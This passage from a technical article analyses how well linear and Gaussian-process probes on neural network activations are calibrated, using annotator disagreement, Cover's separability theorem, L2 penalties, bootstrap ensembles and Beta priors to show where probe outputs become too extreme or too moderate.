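The two kinds of label also mean different things. A doctor's 70% confidence that a scan shows a tumour is a personal judgement, whereas a 70% share means that seven doctors in ten said "tumour". If all ten doctors were 70% confident, they might all say "tumour", and the share would be 100%. To compare the models with the ratings, Jiang and colleagues had to assume that "follows" counts as 1, "neither" as 0.2 and "contradicts" as 0.

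### How good a target is an annotator share?

An annotator share only estimates the ground-truth probability q. With m independent annotators, its standard error is √(q(1 − q) / m). At q = 0.5, the standard error is 0.29 with three annotators, 0.16 with ten, 0.07 with fifty and 0.05 with a hundred. A probe that outputs exactly 0.5 for such inputs will differ from the share of ten annotators by 0.12 on average, even though its output is correct.

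Squared error makes the effect easy to see. The expected squared difference between an output p and the share is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) / m,

which is the ordinary Brier score when m = 1. The noise is the same for every probe, so it doesn't change which probe has the best expected score. It does make every probe look further from the truth than it is. Binned measures suffer less, because the noise averages out over the inputs in a bin.

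Researchers can also use the shares for training. If a share s of the annotators said yes, the average logarithmic penalty over their separate answers is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p),

which is exactly the penalty for a soft label of s. So training on soft labels is equivalent to training on every vote separately. The information goes missing only when a majority vote replaces s with 0 or 1.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm this does. The researchers trained small classifiers on the fixed internal representations of pretrained networks. These classifiers closely resemble probes, but they had two layers and so were not linear. One version was trained on the share of annotators who chose each label, and the other on the majority vote. The images were 1,103 photographs chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement. They came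 from CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each labelled by about fifty people. The texts were sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and messages that people had rated for politeness.

| Data | Inputs | Annotators per input | Accuracy, votes → shares | Divergence from annotators, votes → shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |
| Sentence pairs | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
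| Politeness | 3,700 | 6.7 on average | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |

The divergence is the extra logarithmic penalty a classifier receives because its outputs differ from the annotators' shares. It fell by 32%, 13% and 16%. The paper gives 32% as the average, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. Training on shares did not reliably reduce accuracy on any of the datasets, and it raised accuracy on the sentence pairs. The classifiers' uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely. On the sentence pairs, however, the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28, so even with good targets the classifiers could predict only to a limited extent which pairs people would disagree about.

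In a second study, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained linear classifiers on RoBERTa's fixed activations to predict which of 28 emotions annotators saw in Reddit comments. Their Bayesian classifier had an ECE of 0.193 against majority votes, worse than the 0.107 of an ordinary ensemble of five classifiers trained on the same soft labels. But it was closer to the annotators' shares, at a distance of 0.490 compared with the ensemble's 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inoshita and Ueno conclude that researchers should report both measures, since a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

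That advice is sound, but the case for the Bayesian method is weak. Temperature scaling lowered the ensemble's ECE to 0.078 and its distance to 0.470, both better than the uncorrected Bayesian classifier's scores. The same correction lowered the Bayesian classifier's ECE to 0.079 but raised its distance to 0.528. The Bayesian classifier's original advantage may have come mostly from how extreme its outputs were. Each comment also had only three to five annotators, so the shares were rough.

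### Fuzziness or error?

Frequent disagreement between annotators doesn't prove that a concept is fuzzy, since people also misread instructions and press the wrong key. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish three sources of disagreement, namely the item itself, lasting differences between annotators, and passing lapses. They applied this to 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI that four annotators had labelled with written explanations. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were.

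Differences between items accounted for more of the deviation from the consensus than differences between annotators or between rounds. The odds of a deviation were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, though this figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. It is more telling that annotators seldom rejected their own labels, and that the odds of their doing so were about a third lower for ambiguous items. This suggests that they disagreed with one another because they read the sentences differently, not because they were careless. However, rereading their own explanations may have helped to persuade them. The Princeton students, who had no explanations to reread, often changed their answers about borderline items.

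Annotators' lapses matter most for clear cases. Suppose annotators give the opposite of their intended answer 5% of the time. The expected share of positive labels for an olive falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, but for an obvious apple it falls from 1 to 0.95. A probe that outputs 0.99 for obvious apples is then overconfident about how annotators will label them, though not about the apples themselves. A test of extreme predictions therefore needs an estimate of how often annotators slip, so that it doesn't count their slips against the probe.

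### What a second label adds

With one label per input, it is hard to tell whether an output of 0.5 reflects fuzziness or ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at a group of X-rays and gives each broken bone a 50% chance of needing a cast. Each scan might be ambiguous, with doctors split evenly over it, or half the scans might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels are positive in either case. If a better model can separate the scans, that proves the first model was missing something, but failing to find a better model proves little.

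We can tell whether the scans are ambiguous or clear by getting a second, independent opinion on each one. The two doctors will disagree half the time if every scan is ambiguous, and never if every scan is clear.

The same method works for less extreme cases. For an input with ground-truth probability q, two independent labels are both positive with probability q². Averaged over a group of inputs with the same output,

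(share of inputs with two positive labels) − (share of positive labels)² = variance of q within the group.

With two labels per input, we can distinguish the two probes in the table that always output 0.5. When every ground-truth probability is 0.5, both labels are positive for 25% of inputs, so the variance of the ground-truth probabilities is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. When half the probabilities are 0.9 and half are 0.1, both labels are positive for (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of inputs, so the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. In this second case, a better-informed probe could remove 0.16 of the 0.25 Brier score, and the remaining 0.09 comes from fuzziness.

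Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their model predicts both labels, and is given the first label before it predicts the second. They compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which would not help an expert. If the first label changes the model's prediction for the second, the model had not learned the true probability. In the group with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a positive first label should raise the prediction for the second from 0.5 to 0.82. The product 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) is again 0.16.

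A model that is calibrated on pairs provably also gives the correct variance for each group. This limits how often the model's output can be far from the ground-truth probability. If the variance is 0.0005, for example, at least 95% of the inputs in the group have a ground-truth probability within 0.1 of the output.

Johnson and colleagues then compared methods on CIFAR-10H, including a harder version in which they scrambled the middle of each photograph and added extra classes. For each method, they checked the squared error it predicted for its own outputs against the actual squared error, summed over the classes.

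| Method | Original photographs: predicted / actual | Harder version: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 / 0.052 | 0.033 / 0.145 |
| The same network trained on pairs | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.153 / 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but its members' predictions were as close to one another as before. The same problem could affect Wang and colleagues' probe, which gets its range of classifiers from a Gaussian process. The spread among those classifiers measures ignorance only if the range contains something close to the truth. If it doesn't, the classifiers can all give the same wrong answer.

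Two labels per input give only the mean and variance of the ground-truth probabilities. They can't distinguish a group in which half the probabilities are 0.9 and half are 0.1 from one in which 32% are 1, 32% are 0 and 36% are 0.5, because both groups have the same mean and variance. Telling them apart takes four labels per input. Ahdritz and colleagues define *higher-order calibration* as the ideal in which a model's predicted distribution of probabilities for a group matches the actual distribution. Calibration on sets of k labels per input approximates this ideal, with an error of at most 1/√k for yes-or-no questions.

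They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10H. Estimates of fuzziness became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and using more than two gave a clear gain. The photographs where ignorance was highest relative to fuzziness showed objects from odd angles or in close-up, and people recognised them easily. The photographs where fuzziness was highest were mostly of poor quality, and people disagreed about them.

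A weaker test needs only one label per input. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if its average is right for every group of inputs with the same predicted range. Ordinary calibration requires this only for groups with the same average. Suppose a probabilistic probe gives an average of 0.7 to two groups of equal size, with a narrow range for one and a wide range for the other. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second have positive labels, the probe passes an ordinary calibration test but fails this one. However, a probe can pass this test even if its ranges are far too narrow, as long as its averages are right.

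Repeated labels are not always available. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome, for example, happens only once. The labels must also be independent. If the same annotator labels an input twice, or if two annotators share a habit that most people lack, the labels will agree too often, and the probe's epistemic uncertainty will look larger than it is.

For a probe, the variance within a group may come from too few training examples or from a detail that the chosen layer dropped, such as what distinguishes a lemon from lemon-shaped soap. A researcher can detect both problems with repeated labels, but telling them apart requires training the probe on more examples from the same layer and checking whether the variance falls.

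## Why fitted linear probes give extreme probabilities

Linear probes are usually fitted by *logistic regression*, which chooses the weights that minimise the logarithmic penalty. There are often fewer labelled examples than entries in each activation vector. When this happens, logistic regression drives the probe's outputs on the training inputs towards 0 and 1, whatever the labels are.

### Eight coin flips in 512 dimensions

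Suppose a researcher has eight pictures, each with an activation of 512 entries, and labels them by tossing a coin, with four coming up positive. The ground-truth probability is 0.5 for every picture, so the correct output is always 0.5.

The weights must satisfy eight equations in 512 unknowns to give each picture a chosen weighted sum. Unless one of the activations is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any choice of sums. The optimiser can therefore give every positive picture a sum of c and every negative picture a sum of −c, which makes the average penalty log(1 + e⁻ᶜ).

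| c | Output for positive pictures | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The penalty falls with every increase in c and never reaches a minimum. Equivalently, the *likelihood*, which is the probability that the probe gives to its own training labels, keeps rising towards 1 as the weights grow. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) note in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression has no finite solution in this case, and that an approximate solution with very large weights is nearly a step function.

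In practice the optimiser has to stop at some point. If it stops when the average penalty reaches 0.0001, c is 9.2 and every training output is within about 0.0001 of its label. The output on a new picture depends on how closely its activation resembles the training activations. Suppose the entries are independent draws from a bell curve, so that the eight training activations are nearly at right angles, and the optimiser has found the smallest weights that give these sums. If a new picture's activation is 0.8 times that of a positive training picture plus an unrelated remainder, its sum is about 7.4 and its output about 0.999. If the activation is unrelated to all eight, the sum is usually within 1 or 2 of zero, and only 6% of such pictures get an output below 0.1 or above 0.9.

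That share rises to 34% if the optimiser runs until the penalty falls to 0.00000001. The evidence is the same eight coin tosses, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the stopping rule.

Near-certain outputs would have been right if the pictures had shown four apples and four hammers. But the probe would have given equally extreme outputs on its training pictures however they were labelled, so these outputs are not evidence that the concept is clear-cut.

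Soft labels help somewhat. If 60% of annotators say yes to a picture, its penalty is lowest when the sum is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which finite weights can produce. But a unanimous vote gives a label of 0 or 1, and the weights again grow without limit. If three annotators label each picture and each says yes with probability 0.5, a quarter of votes will be unanimous on average, and the probability of at least one unanimous vote among eight pictures is 0.90.

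### How long the labels stay separable

Training data are *separable* if some hyperplane has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative examples on the other. A hyperplane is the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The engineer Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens by chance. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considers n points in d dimensions, no d of which are linearly dependent, a condition called *general position*. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label them, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

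C(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1 choose 0) + C(n−1 choose 1) + … + C(n−1 choose d−1)],

where each term in the brackets is a binomial coefficient.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny tilt will put the point on either side, so that labelling of the old points can be extended in two ways. Otherwise it can be extended in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways is C(n, d − 1), and

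C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

The constant b counts as one more dimension, so a probe with 512 weights has d = 513. The chance that coin-flip labels are separable is then as follows.

| Examples | Chance of separable labels |
|---|---|
| 513 or fewer | 1 |
| 900 | 0.99999 |
| 1,026 | 0.5 |
| 1,100 | 0.013 |
| 1,200 | under one in a million |

If labels are assigned by coin flip and the activations are in general position, the two classes have exactly a 50% chance of being linearly separable when there are twice as many examples as adjustable parameters. Real activations are not always in general position. For example, two pictures with the same activation and opposite labels are never separable. But labels with a real pattern tend to stay separable at larger numbers of examples than coin-flip labels do.

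Cover also asked how far separable training data determine the label of a new point. The label is ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the training data but put the new point on opposite sides. With no more examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. With 1,024 examples in 512 dimensions, a new point still has about a 95% chance of being ambiguous, averaged over all separable labellings. Cover's calculation ignores that real examples tend to cluster by category, which makes some hyperplanes much more plausible than others. But the eight pictures alone don't rule out either label for any other picture, so an output of 0.999 must depend on some further assumption.

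### Over-confidence with plenty of data

When the data are not separable, the weights stay finite, but Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression is still over-confident under assumptions that should favour it. The inputs follow a standard bell curve in d dimensions, the chance of a positive label is exactly the logistic function of some true weighted sum, and the fit has no penalty on large weights. As d and the number of examples n grow with d/n fixed at a small value, the share of positives among inputs with output p is lower than p for every p between 0.5 and 1. The gap is roughly a constant times d/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. Below 0.5, the share of positives is higher than p, so the outputs are too extreme on both sides.

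The reason is that the optimiser has d weights to adjust and partly fits chance patterns in the training labels. The fitted weight vector therefore points in a slightly wrong direction, and it is also too long for how well it points. Let L be its length, L* the length of the true weight vector, and θ the angle between them. For an input with fitted sum z, the true sum is

(L*/L) cos θ × z + L* sin θ × Z,

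where Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. Suppose L* = 2, L = 3 and cos θ = 0.8. An output of 0.90 means z = 2.2, so the average true sum is only 1.17, which corresponds to 0.76. The random term then lowers the figure further, because the logistic function flattens out towards 1 and an upward error adds less than a downward error takes away. The actual share of positives is about 0.71.

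In simulations with 100 dimensions, Bai and colleagues found over-confidence with 400, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and it shrank as the number of examples grew. Logistic regression was also over-confident when they fitted it to 25,000 photographs with 3,072 features each, although the features did not follow a bell curve and there were five categories instead of two. But the result depends on the logistic function. Bai and colleagues constructed a different function for which the fitted classifier is slightly under-confident for outputs between 0.50 and 0.51.

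Textbook theory, which holds d fixed while n grows, predicts that errors in either direction are about equally likely. The theorem shows that this prediction is unreliable when a probe has thousands of weights. However, the theorem covers only fits without a penalty on the weights, and researchers often add a penalty.

### What the training data could support

To tell whether a probe handled its evidence badly or had too little, we need to compare its output with the best judgement the evidence allows, as well as with the ground-truth probability. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) calculates the ground-truth probability, the output of logistic regression and the *Bayes-optimal* probability for the same new input. The Bayes-optimal probability averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors,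 counting each according to its probability given the training data. It is the best judgement anyone could make from those data, but calculating it requires knowing how the data arose, including how noisy the labels are.

With few examples per dimension, the Bayes-optimal probabilities stay close to 0.5, and they approach the ground truth as examples accumulate. In this setting, sensitivity to evidence follows from Bayes' rule and the assumption that all directions for the true weights are equally likely at the start, so it needs no support from psychology.

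With ten examples per dimension and moderate noise, logistic regression mislabelled 17.4% of new inputs, compared with 17.3% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. The error rate would be 14.8% if the true weights were known. Logistic regression was almost as accurate as the training data allowed, but it was clearly over-confident, while the Bayes-optimal probabilities were calibrated at every level.

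With much noisier labels, the data stayed separable up to about 2.4 examples per dimension. Below that point, on average only half of the inputs with an output of 0.75 had positive labels, because the weights are so large that only inputs almost exactly on the hyperplane get intermediate outputs, and those inputs are about equally likely to have either label. Nearly all other outputs are close to 0 or 1, even though someone who knew the true weights would mislabel 35% of new inputs.

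With more examples, over-confidence at 0.75 levelled off at about 0.001 instead of falling to zero, because Clarté and colleagues generated the labels with a curve slightly different from the logistic function. That amount is negligible, but a real concept could fit a linear probe much less well.

With ten examples per dimension, inputs with the same logistic output had similar Bayes-optimal probabilities, so rescaling an ordinary probe's outputs would bring them much closer to those probabilities. A single correction works for every input because in this model the training data are about equally informative about each new one. But a deployed monitor also receives prompts unlike any in its training set, and its outputs on those should get a larger correction than its outputs on familiar prompts.

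### What a penalty on the weights repairs

The usual remedy for runaway weights is an *L2 penalty*, which adds (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) to the average logarithmic penalty. Larger weights now have a cost, so there is always a finite solution, and a higher λ gives smaller weights. For the eight coin-flip pictures, with the same bell-curve activations as before, the outputs are approximately these:

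| λ | Positive training picture | New picture that resembles it | Typical unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, stopped at c = 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.76 or 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.70 or 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.59 or 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 or 0.49 |

All four rows use the same evidence, so the differences in how extreme their outputs are come from λ. A λ of 100 is appropriate for coin flips, but it would also give an obvious apple a probability of only 0.57. Eight labels are hardly enough to tell which case applies.

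Researchers usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out examples. Clarté and colleagues compared choosing the value with the fewest errors and choosing the one with the lowest logarithmic penalty. The two methods were about equally accurate. Minimising the logarithmic penalty gave much less over-confident outputs in most settings, and even slightly under-confident ones with few examples, but it gave more over-confident outputs than minimising errors when examples were plentiful and noisy. In the cases they examined, the inputs it gave an output of 0.75 also varied more in their Bayes-optimal probabilities, so better calibration on average did not mean better probabilities for individual inputs.

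Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Early Stopping* why one value of λ may not minimise both parts of a classifier's expected penalty. These parts are calibration error and *refinement error*, which is the penalty that remains after the best possible relabelling of the classifier's outputs. Refinement error falls as resolution rises, and rescaling the weights does not change it.

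In their model, each class of inputs follows a bell curve of the same shape around its own centre. Refinement then depends only on the direction of the weight vector. A classifier is calibrated when the vector's length, its "confidence level", equals its "expertise level", a measure of how well its direction separates the classes. If the confidence level is 4 and the expertise level is 2, halving every weight removes the calibration error. An output of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and the ranking of the inputs stays the same.

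Changing λ alters both the direction and the length, and the best λ for one may not be the best for the other. Berta and colleagues show that, with 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the λ with the lowest total penalty was not the best for either. Choosing λ for refinement and then rescaling the weights lowered the penalty by 2%, and by as much as 25% in other versions of the model.

So it makes sense to choose the λ that gives the best ranking and correct the scale afterwards. But the correction needs labelled examples that the probe has not seen, and a researcher with only eight has none to spare. A single scaling factor is guaranteed to remove the calibration error only under the model's assumptions, which include equally common classes. If one class is more common, the constant needs correcting too.

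Training with an L2 penalty of any strength produces a single weight vector and no information about the others that fit about as well. A probe trained on eight labels and one trained on 100,000 can therefore both give 0.55, although one more label should change the first output much more than the second, as with the two observers of the coin. A Bayesian probe averages over the classifiers that fit, and the amount of disagreement among them can distinguish the two cases.

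### Rare concepts

Cover's even odds at two examples per dimension apply when positive and negative labels are equally likely. When positives are rare, the data stay separable for much longer. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, derive a formula for the threshold when activations follow bell curves. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the formula gives these values:

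| Share of positive labels | Separable up to (examples per dimension) | In 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 11.5 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 19 | 9,800 |

A probe for a request that makes up 1% of the training prompts could therefore fit random labels perfectly even with nearly 10,000 examples. The number of positive examples matters most here, and there would be only about a hundred.

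Lyu and colleagues also show that overfitting harms the rare class more. They study the separating hyperplane with the widest margin between the classes, which unpenalised logistic regression approaches on separable data. Every training example lies at least a minimum distance from this hyperplane. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 15% of them positive, in 4,000 dimensions, the fit had pushed more than half of the positive training examples out to exactly that distance. New positives are not pushed out in this way, so many fall close to the hyperplane or on the wrong side. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in real network activations, including 768-entry activations for 6,377 film reviews, of which 2% were negative.

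In another set of simulations, the error rate on the rare class approached 100% as that class became rarer, while the error rate on the common class approached 0. A probe for cyberattack requests could therefore give most real attacks a low score. Moving the hyperplane towards the common class evens out the two error rates, but even with this correction, calibration got worse as positives became rarer. Lyu and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1 in these tests, so weights growing without limit can't explain the result.

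A researcher can instead train on equal numbers of positives and negatives, but the outputs then reflect a base rate of 50%. If only 1% of inputs are actually positive, an output of 0.90 that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data must be corrected from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08.

### Why resampling helps so little

The *bootstrap* is a common way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular data collected. Wang and colleagues use it to build a *bootstrap ensemble of linear probes*, one of the methods they compare with their own probe. The ensemble has 100 logistic regression probes, each trained on a random sample of the original observations. Each sample is drawn with replacement and is as large as the original dataset, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The average of the 100 outputs is the ensemble's judged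 probability, and their spread is meant to measure its uncertainty.

If a hyperplane separates the original data, it also separates every resample, since a resample contains only examples from the original. Every probe in the ensemble therefore also has weights that grow without limit during fitting. Resampling can also make inseparable data separable, because a large resample contains only about 63% of the original examples and the rest are repeats. With coin-flip labels in 512 dimensions, a single probe fitted to 1,400 examples almost certainly has finite weights, but a resample has only about 885 distinct examples and is almost certainly separable.

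Averaging makes the outputs somewhat less extreme. In the example with eight coin flips, a given training picture appears in 66% of resamples. For a new picture that resembles only that one, the ensemble members trained on the original output about 0.999 and the rest average about 0.5. The ensemble therefore outputs 0.83, which is better than 0.999 but still far from the correct 0.5.

The softening almost disappears when several training examples are alike. Suppose three of the eight are nearly identical pictures of olives, all labelled "fruit". If 60% of people call an olive a fruit, all three get that label about one time in five. Only 2% of resamples leave out all three pictures, so nearly every member gives a new olive an output close to 1. The members agree because the bootstrap varies which pictures each one is trained on but keeps each picture's label fixed, even though another annotator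 might have chosen a different label. Wang and colleagues observed extreme outputs of this kind in an experiment with deliberately fuzzy labels.

The members can also agree when they have no relevant evidence. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights, or that uses an L2 penalty, builds its weight vector entirely from the training activations. If a new activation is at right angles to all of them, every member's weighted sum is 0 before the constant is added. If the constant is also 0, all 100 members output exactly 0.5. Because these outputs don't vary, they look like a precise measurement of a concept that divides people evenly, even though none of the training examples has any bearing on the input.

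## How a Bayesian probe turns evidence into probability

A Bayesian probe starts with a *prior*, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each classifier before anyone has labelled an input. Each label makes the classifiers that gave it a high probability more plausible and the others less so. The updated distribution is called the *posterior*. The judged probability is the average of the classifiers' outputs, weighted by their plausibility under the posterior. How fast this average approaches 0 or 1 depends on both the prior and the labels.

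### One input and one label

Suppose several people independently label one picture of an olive, and let g be its ground-truth probability. A convenient prior for g is the *Beta distribution*, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to gᵅ⁻¹(1 − g)ᵝ⁻¹ and whose average is α/(α + β). Bayes' rule then becomes counting: a positive label adds 1 to α and a negative label adds 1 to β. Starting from Beta(ε, ε), the judged probability after n₁ positive and n₀ negative labels is

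(ε + n₁) / (2ε + n₁ + n₀).

| Prior | What it assumes about g | After one positive label | Positive labels in a row needed for 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 81% chance of being below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Every value equally likely | 0.67 | 10 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 93% chance of being between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.52 | 100 |

So the number of labels needed for an extreme prediction depends on how often concepts are clear-cut. One person's answer is almost enough if they nearly always are, but it is weak evidence if they are nearly always fuzzy.

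Data on how often annotators agree can help to choose between these priors. The judged probability after one label is the chance that a second annotator will give the same answer, so the three priors imply that two annotators agree on about 92%, 67% and 52% of inputs. If annotators agree 75% of the time on this kind of concept, and both answers are equally common, ε should be 0.5.

### A Gaussian process over classifiers

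A probe with a separate Beta distribution for every input would be useless, because a label on one olive picture would not change its prediction for another. Wang and colleagues link inputs through their activations with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The function's value at each input follows a bell curve, and a formula called the *kernel* gives the covariance between its values at two inputs.

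A bell curve can't describe g directly, since g has to lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues' *Gaussian process probe* (GPP) therefore uses a construction from Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*. A draw from Beta(α, β) has the same distribution as t₁/(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are independent draws from Gamma distributions, which cover the positive numbers, with shapes α and β. Writing f₁ = log t₁ and f₂ = log t₂ gives

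g = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ), where f = f₁ − f₂.

This is the logistic function again, with f in place of the weighted sum. The probe models f₁ and f₂, its two *latent functions*, as independent Gaussian processes.

The log of a Gamma variable doesn't follow a bell curve, so Milios and colleagues replace each Gamma distribution with a log-normal one that has the same mean and variance. The log of the new variable follows a bell curve with variance v = log(1 + 1/α) and mean log α − v/2, where α is the shape of the Gamma distribution.

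They call this replacement reasonable but imperfect for small shapes. At the shape of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues use, it is very poor. The log of the Gamma variable has a variance of 101, while the bell curve that replaces it has a variance of 2.4. An exact Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives a 64% probability that g is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, while the approximation gives 4%. The approximation therefore loses much of the assumption that concepts are clear-cut, even before any labels are used. Wang and colleagues suggest that users plot both distributions and, if necessary, use a different ε in the approximation to get a closer match.

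Their *cosine kernel* determines how far a label's influence spreads:

k(a, a′) = v × (a·a′ + 1) / √((‖a‖² + 1)(‖a′‖² + 1)),

where a·a′ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of the activation. This is v times the cosine of the angle between the two activations, after adding an entry of 1 to each for the constant term. (The paper prints ‖a‖ where the formula needs ‖a‖², which would not give every input the same prior variance, as Wang and colleagues intend.) A label has its full effect on an identical activation and almost none on a long activation at right angles. Length itself hardly matters, so an activation ten times longer than any in the training set counts as familiar if it points in a familiar direction.

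With this kernel, every classifier drawn from the process is a linear probe on rescaled activations. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) also fits Bayesian linear models to a network's activations, but those models predict each layer's output from the previous layer's output rather than predicting a concept label.

A label enters the GPP as a pair of noisy measurements. If it is positive, the probe treats f₁ as having been measured at

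y′ = log(ε + s) − v′/2, with noise variance v′ = log(1 + 1/(ε + s)),

and f₂ as having been measured at its prior mean μ with noise variance v. A negative label swaps the two. The number s is the label's *strength*. Since everything now follows a bell curve, the posterior has an exact formula. Let A be the labelled activations, K the matrix of covariances between them, N the diagonal matrix of noise variances and y the list of measurements of f₁. For a new activation a,

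mean of f₁(a) = μ + k(a, A)(K + N)⁻¹(y − μ),

variance of f₁(a) = v − k(a, A)(K + N)⁻¹k(A, a).

The same formulas hold for f₂ with its own measurements and noise. The mean of f is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The calculation uses no optimiser, so it avoids the problem in logistic regression of weights that keep growing until training stops.

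Milios and colleagues tested their classifier on nine datasets and found it well calibrated, at a fraction of the computing time of standard Gaussian process classification. But the smallest training set had about 11,000 examples, and they used a different kernel. Their results are good evidence that the approximation works with plenty of data, but not that it works with two or eight labels. They also found no value of ε that was best on every dataset.

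### Counting each label five times

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and the strength s to 5. A strength of 1 would be ordinary Bayesian updating. A strength of 5 counts one person's answer as much as five independent answers, so one positive label turns Beta(0.1, 0.1) into Beta(5.1, 0.1), and the judged probability is 5.1/5.2 = 0.98 instead of 0.92.

For the judged probability, this has the same effect as a more clear-cut prior. Dividing the top and bottom by 5 gives

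(0.1 + 5n₁) / (0.2 + 5n₁ + 5n₀) = (0.02 + n₁) / (0.04 + n₁ + n₀),

which is ordinary updating from Beta(0.02, 0.02). The spread of the posterior is a different matter. After six positive and four negative labels the judged probability is 0.60 either way, but the standard deviation of g is 0.15 with ordinary updating and 0.07 with a strength of 5. The narrower spread would be right if fifty people had answered, not ten.

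Researchers have debated the same practice in Bayesian neural networks, where it is called *tempering*. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes the objection that tempering departs from the Bayesian posterior, and proposes a more confident prior instead. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues show that tempering amounts to counting each label several times. They defend it as a practical way to express the belief that labels contain little noise, which is realistic for many standard image datasets. They also show that a smaller ε can give the same confidence while counting each label only once.

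Another defence concerns how people collect labels. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) considers datasets that include an image only if all S annotators gave it the same label. Each label in such a dataset stands for S answers, which would appear to justify a strength of S. However, *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that the weight needed to get good results did not match the number of annotators, and that a much smaller weight could be enough. The defence also doesn't apply to a fuzzy concept with one annotator per picture, because each label then stands for only one answer.

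The log-normal approximation also reacts to repeated labels in a way that exact Beta updating does not. The following judged probabilities are calculated from Wang and colleagues' formulas, for labels that all fall on the same activation:

| Labels | Exact Beta updating, strength 1 | GPP, strength 1 | GPP, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Very many, 60% positive | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
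| Very many, 75% positive | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Very many, 90% positive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Very many, all positive | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A strength of 5 helps with clear-cut concepts, because unanimous labels can push the output above 0.96. But it pulls the output for fuzzy concepts towards 0.5, and more labels don't correct this. Positive labels measure f₁ much more precisely (noise variance 0.18) than negative labels do (2.4), so they largely determine f₁. In the same way, negative labels largely determine f₂. With many labels of both kinds, both latent functions end up near the same high value, and the difference between them is too small.

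Wang and colleagues report that their probe gave the olive a 57% probability of being a fruit, which they describe as a match for the human figure of 60%. The calculation also gives 57% when 60% of the labels are positive. The agreement may be a coincidence, since real pictures have different activations.

### How averaging moderates confidence

At each input, the posterior for f is a normal distribution with mean m and variance k, and the judged probability is the average of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ) over that distribution. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, MacKay argued that a classifier should output such an average. He called this "moderation" because the average is less extreme than the output of the single most probable classifier.

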